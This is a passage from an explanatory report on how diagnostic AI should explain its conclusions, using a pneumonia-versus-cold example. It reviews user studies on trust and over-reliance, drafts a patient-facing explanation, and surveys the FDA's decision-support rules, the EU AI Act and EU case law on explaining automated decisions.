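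Woodcock and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found less of an effect. They had 750 healthy people in the UK watch a three-minute video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot explained its diagnosis with the main symptoms, the count of 8,217 people or a counterfactual ("If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache"), or it gave no explanation. Participants then answered 12 questions about trust.

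The kind of explanation made no significant difference for either disease (P = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis), even though one of the four options was no explanation. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that different explanations produce "significantly different levels of trust" when people know little about a disease, but the P value of 0.09 for temporal arteritis doesn't support that.

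The disease mattered more. When the chatbot gave the main symptoms or the count, participants on average trusted the diagnosis of temporal arteritis more than the diagnosis of migraine, but rated their understanding lower. The differences were modest, and nobody in the study was ill. But if people believe explanations more readily when they understand them less, an app can most easily gain the trust of the users least able to notice a mistake.

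The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared two ways of explaining a healthcare prediction, SHAP and a simpler method called Occlusion-1. People trusted the simpler method more and felt they understood it better. But once the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text. The study measured how well people thought they understood the explanations, which is easier to improve than their actual understanding.

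Doctors and patients also seem to like different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study where physicians and stand-ins for patients judged explanations of a clinical scenario. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. A University of Twente thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a scenario about a slow-growing brain tumour. The patient group preferred long descriptions of how the disease works, while the doctors preferred brief statements of cause.

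Patients may like counterfactuals because a statement such as "If you had a fever, we would advise you to see a doctor" gives them something to check and something to do. But both studies measured preferences and satisfaction, and a user who is satisfied with an explanation may still not seek care for a serious illness such as pneumonia.

Patients also use chatbots to check what their doctors tell them. Most participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reported that AI maintained or strengthened their trust in physicians. One, who had stomach pain and suspected a virus, accepted his doctor's view that his diet was the cause after a chatbot had suggested the same. That is a good result if the chatbot reached its answer independently, but the agreement means much less if a patient types in the doctor's diagnosis first,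 as Lopez and colleagues' experiments with doctors' own opinions suggest.

### Whether people get the answer right

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,302 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read excerpts from radiology reports and decided whether each described something normal or abnormal. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved accuracy, especially when the AI's confidence was high or the reader's was low.

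The explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, at least for readers whose first impression was also wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these readers had initially chosen the same one as the AI, and seeing the reasons for its answer made them more likely to change their minds. Genc and colleagues had predicted this, because a weak argument can make people doubt a conclusion they already hold. For patients, the opposite case is more worrying, in which someone rightly suspects pneumonia but changes his mind because of the software.

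The explanation was also unusually easy to check because the reader could compare it with the radiologist's words, whereas a person with a cough has no such text to check an explanation against.

In their skin study, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 laypeople as well as the primary care physicians. The laypeople had to decide whether a mole might be cancer. According to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh*, every form of AI help made them more accurate on average, mainly because they followed the AI. When it was wrong, they made more mistakes. The effect was clearest with explanations written by a language model, which also made people more confident in their wrong answers. Vague but plausible explanations were sometimes the more convincing ones, and the people who relied most on the AI tended to be those who did worst without it.

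This is over-reliance, which clinicians also show, and the users most likely to show it were those who most needed help. The comparison with physicians is less clear, because the physicians' accuracy was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. The laypeople chose between two answers, so they would have been right about half the time by guessing, and wrong advice could noticeably lower their accuracy.

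In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked people what they would do about an illness, which neither earlier experiment did. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they liked, such as a search engine.

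On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people who did not use them.

Part of the loss happened because users left out important symptoms, and part because many users saw the right answer but didn't pick it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations or slightly more. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues didn't compare different explanations, so we can't say that a better one would have helped. But both failures suggest trying software that displays what the user has and hasn't entered and shows why one condition fits better than another.

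### A draft for the cough and the stuffy head

For the running case, such an explanation could look like this:

For a patient who enters a cough and a stuffy nose, the software could give this explanation: "This is most likely a cold, which often causes both of your symptoms. Pneumonia also causes a cough, but a stuffy nose makes it less likely. Among 100 people who see a doctor with these symptoms, about 4 have pneumonia. With a fever, the number rises to about 10. You haven't entered your temperature or whether you are short of breath, so please check both now. **Contact a doctor today** if you have a temperature of 38 °C or more, are more breathless than usual, have chest pain, cough up blood, or start to recover and then get worse. If you are over 65, pregnant, or have a heart or lung disease or a weak immune system, call even if your symptoms seem mild. **Call an ambulance** if you struggle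 to breathe while resting, your lips turn blue or grey, or you become confused. If none of this applies, rest at home, and see a doctor if you still have the cough after three weeks. This app can't listen to your chest, so it can't rule out pneumonia."

The numbers come from the earlier calculations, which assumed a likelihood ratio for the stuffy nose. The software's maker would have to replace these numbers with real counts and have doctors check the warning signs. "About 4 in 100" is easier to picture than "3.6%", and it prevents the user from reading "most likely a cold" as "certainly a cold".

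The warning signs are things the patient can observe at home. The list leaves out crackles, which require a stethoscope to hear, and a fast heartbeat, because many people don't know how to take a pulse.

Nobody has tested this text, and people might like it and still make the wrong choice. A fair trial would give one group only the conclusion and another the full explanation, include some people who have pneumonia, and count how many in each group choose the right level of care.

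If the patient sees a doctor, he can take the explanation with him. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that AI should help patients arrive with what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. The explanation's list of symptoms and missing measurements would prepare him better than the word "pneumonia", because the doctor can start by taking his temperature and listening to his chest.

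## What the law requires diagnostic software to show

When a program diagnoses pneumonia, the law could require two kinds of information. One is an explanation of the individual case, such as "a temperature of 39.6 °C raised the probability from 4% to 10%", which a patient needs if his temperature was mistyped. The other is a description of the system, such as who the test patients were and how many of them had pneumonia. This is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the program.

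### Four criteria for avoiding device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended for diagnosing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
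- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A maker can sell a program that doctors can't review in this way, but it then counts as a device. Before selling many kinds of device, the maker has to give the FDA evidence that they are safe and effective. An opaque program that does well in tests can still reach hospitals, as London would want.

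A readable program, however, may reach doctors without the FDA checking its accuracy. A maker could sell general practitioners a balance sheet for pneumonia that starts from an emergency department's prior of 43%, and under the law, it would be up to the doctors to notice that this prior doesn't fit their patients.

### What the FDA recommends showing

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, with a minor correction about urgent decisions. It isn't binding, and makers can use other methods if doctors can still review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

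- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language summary of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

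So the review criterion covers both the system and the individual case. The FDA adds that doctors will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria. It also advises makers to put the most important information first so that doctors aren't overwhelmed.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor can see a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, whether the training and test cases were independent, or which variables most influenced the result.

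The FDA's recommendations cover much of the list of what a user needs to see, but they don't specifically include the prior probability, the direction and size of each weight, or why pneumonia fits better than a cold. So a maker could probably satisfy the agency without telling the doctor that a stuffy nose counts against pneumonia.

The review criterion is harder to apply to software based on a language model. At a town hall for industry, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that such software may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. He didn't say what "the basis" means for this kind of software. A chatbot that cites sound studies could qualify if it means the medical grounds for the diagnosis. But it could instead mean whatever led the model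 to its answer, and the chatbot's written reasons are an unreliable guide to that, even when they cite sound studies.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the review criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites *automation bias*, over-reliance in which a doctor follows wrong advice or fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. The agency argues that this gets worse in an emergency, and cites a 2004 conference paper on the bias in time-critical decisions.

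An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, even if it displays every finding it used. The same goes for a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. But Deoras said that neither predicting something within 24 hours nor being used in acute care makes software a device by itself. It depends on whether the doctor has time to consider the reasons. A general practitioner usually has time if a coughing patient can talk in full sentences.

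The review criterion is about whether a doctor can check a recommendation, and the FDA is right that she can't if she has no time to read the reasons for it. But many doctors don't check recommendations even when they can. In several trials, clinicians followed wrong advice despite being given an explanation, and some of them had no time limit.

A maker could find out whether doctors check the software's verdicts by running a trial in which some are deliberately wrong. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but Deoras said the agency had no specific advice on what kind of test would be enough.

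### Three versions of the pneumonia program

If a general practitioner enters a patient's cough, stuffy nose and temperature into a diagnostic tool, those entries are medical information. So is a single C-reactive protein result from the patient's record. Hourly oxygen readings would be a pattern from a sensor, and a program that analysed them would be a device.

If the program lists pneumonia, a cold and bronchitis in order of probability, with the information the FDA recommends, it can avoid regulation. If it displays only "pneumonia", it gives a specific diagnosis instead of supporting the doctor's own, which makes it a device. When only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, software that gives just that one and meets the other criteria is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices against it.

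For a diagnosis, the exception applies when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The running example's initial diagnosis of pneumonia wouldn't qualify, because a cold is far more probable in someone with a cough and a stuffy nose. Even with the emergency department's prior, the probability of pneumonia is only 35%.

Deoras said that the FDA would also apply the exception to a single risk score, where giving one is clinically appropriate. The FDA might therefore exempt from enforcement a screen that displays "probability of pneumonia: 3.6%", but not one that displays only the word "pneumonia".

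A program that reads X-rays is a device because it analyses a medical image. It remains a device even if it explains its conclusions or gives a ranked list of diseases instead of a single diagnosis. But if a radiologist reads the X-ray and writes "shadow in the lower right lung", software that uses only her report can still qualify as a non-device.

If a program combines an opaque image reader with a readable balance sheet, the FDA would regulate the image reader but might not regulate the balance sheet. It treats sound similarly. A program can use the word "cough" without becoming a device, but one that records the cough and analyses the sound waves to diagnose bronchitis is a device.

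Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device because its user isn't a health professional. Adding a better explanation doesn't change that, although under older policies the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some patient software that it considers low-risk. Makers therefore lack this incentive to explain a diagnosis to the users who are least able to judge it by themselves.

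### Testing software somewhat like a clinician

These rules don't specify how the FDA should evaluate a chatbot that is a device. In August 2026, the agency released a discussion paper on software that generates text and other content, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't change any policy, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the ideas.

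The FDA's discussion paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps makers get such products approved, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive. Software for patients may count as riskier because patients can't check the output.

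According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA thinks it impractical to test every input that a generative AI device might receive. Medical schools can't test a student on every possible patient either, so the agency is considering an approach based on how clinicians qualify. The maker would first run a broad set of tests on the software without patients, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, which could range from old patient records to a trial. One option is to run the software in a clinic without showing anyone its output.

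Innolitics lists ten things that the tests could cover, and several would expose faults in a chatbot that diagnoses pneumonia:

- *Calibration*: false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.
- *Information gathering*: testers check whether the list of possible diagnoses is complete and whether the software settles on one too early.
- *Robustness*: they repeat a case, reword it and change the order of the information.
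- *Communication*: they look at automation bias, among other things.

None of the ten items on the FDA's list is specifically about explanations. A supervisor would ask a medical student why she had diagnosed pneumonia and might fail her for a bad answer, even if the diagnosis was correct. Software could do well on the list even if the reasons it gave had nothing to do with how it reached its diagnoses. The robustness tests could cover part of this gap if they included planted hints, such as a false diagnosis in the patient's record.

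The proposal would move the FDA closer to London's view that tested performance can justify trust. It would produce a description of the system, mainly for the agency, but would not give patients an account of their own cases.

Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering in its paper whether to measure "the combined performance of the clinician and device working together", depending on the intended use. This would test explanations indirectly, because the result would fall if an explanation led doctors to accept wrong diagnoses and rise if it helped them catch errors.

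The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because pre-launch studies are expensive and cover only one version of the software. Such monitoring would be difficult for pneumonia, though, because the diagnosis on admission to hospital often differs from the one at discharge. A maker that compared the software's conclusions with the first diagnosis in the record would count some correct conclusions as errors.

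RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants software to be tested on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and wants a report of where it is unreliable. This is sensible, because a warning such as "often misses pneumonia in people over 80" is more useful to a doctor than a general pass mark.

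The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at his next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells him to change his medication immediately. This is true, but a patient with pneumonia who reads "probably a cold" may never make an appointment.

Any rules are probably some time away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. It also notes that the FDA's new paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices.

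Sources disagree about whether any device that uses generative AI in a regulated way is already on sale. MedTech Dive reports that none is, while Innolitics describes one, from UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. They may disagree because UpDoc's software uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for the medical decisions.

### Decision support in health records

A separate federal rule covers decision support inside certified electronic health records, whether or not the decision support is a medical device. Since January 2025, the federal office for health information technology has required developers of certified records to show users a standard set of facts about any decision support the developers supply. The set for predictive models has 31 items, including the model's purpose, its inputs, the uses to avoid, how the developers tested it and how well it performed.

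These facts describe the system. A doctor could learn from them that the developers had tested a pneumonia model only on emergency patients, but not that the model had used a temperature of 39.6 °C for her patient.

In December 2025 the health information office proposed removing these requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital that wants the information would do well to require it in its contract with the supplier. Congress may also change how the FDA and the health information office divide oversight of AI health products. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which products belong to each agency. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

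### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. As adopted, that category includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, and therefore most diagnostic software.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". These requirements mainly concern the system as a whole, and the article doesn't specify what a screen must show for each patient. A hospital could still argue that it can't interpret a diagnosis of pneumonia given without an explanation.

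Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, which also worries the FDA, and override or stop the system. The article covers individual cases as well as the system as a whole, since nobody can sensibly override a verdict without some reason to doubt it. It doesn't prescribe any form of explanation.

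Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects him, and he thinks the decision harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. He can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

However, the right covers only systems listed in the Act's third annex, which includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency but not ordinary diagnostic software. A patient whom the sorting software put at the back of the queue could use Article 86, but one whose doctor's software wrongly diagnosed pneumonia generally couldn't.

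Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements take effect only through later rules under device law. Under that proposal, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer directly bind the maker of a pneumonia program.

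### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know why.

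The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person can see.

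This is the clearest legal requirement to explain the individual case, along with enough about the system to make sense of the explanation. The explanation must also be faithful, since it concerns the procedure the company actually applied. The Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. For the patient with the mistyped temperature, a counterfactual could be "With a temperature of 36.9 °C, the program would not have diagnosed pneumonia."

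However, the right covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. It normally doesn't apply if a doctor considers the program's output and then makes her own diagnosis. An app's suggestion that a user has a cold may not count as a "decision", but an automatic refusal to give a patient an appointment might.

The Court has interpreted "solely" fairly broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose doctors almost always follow the program might owe its patients an explanation. But both cases were about credit, and a court might decide that a doctor who examines the patient is doing more than passing on a score.
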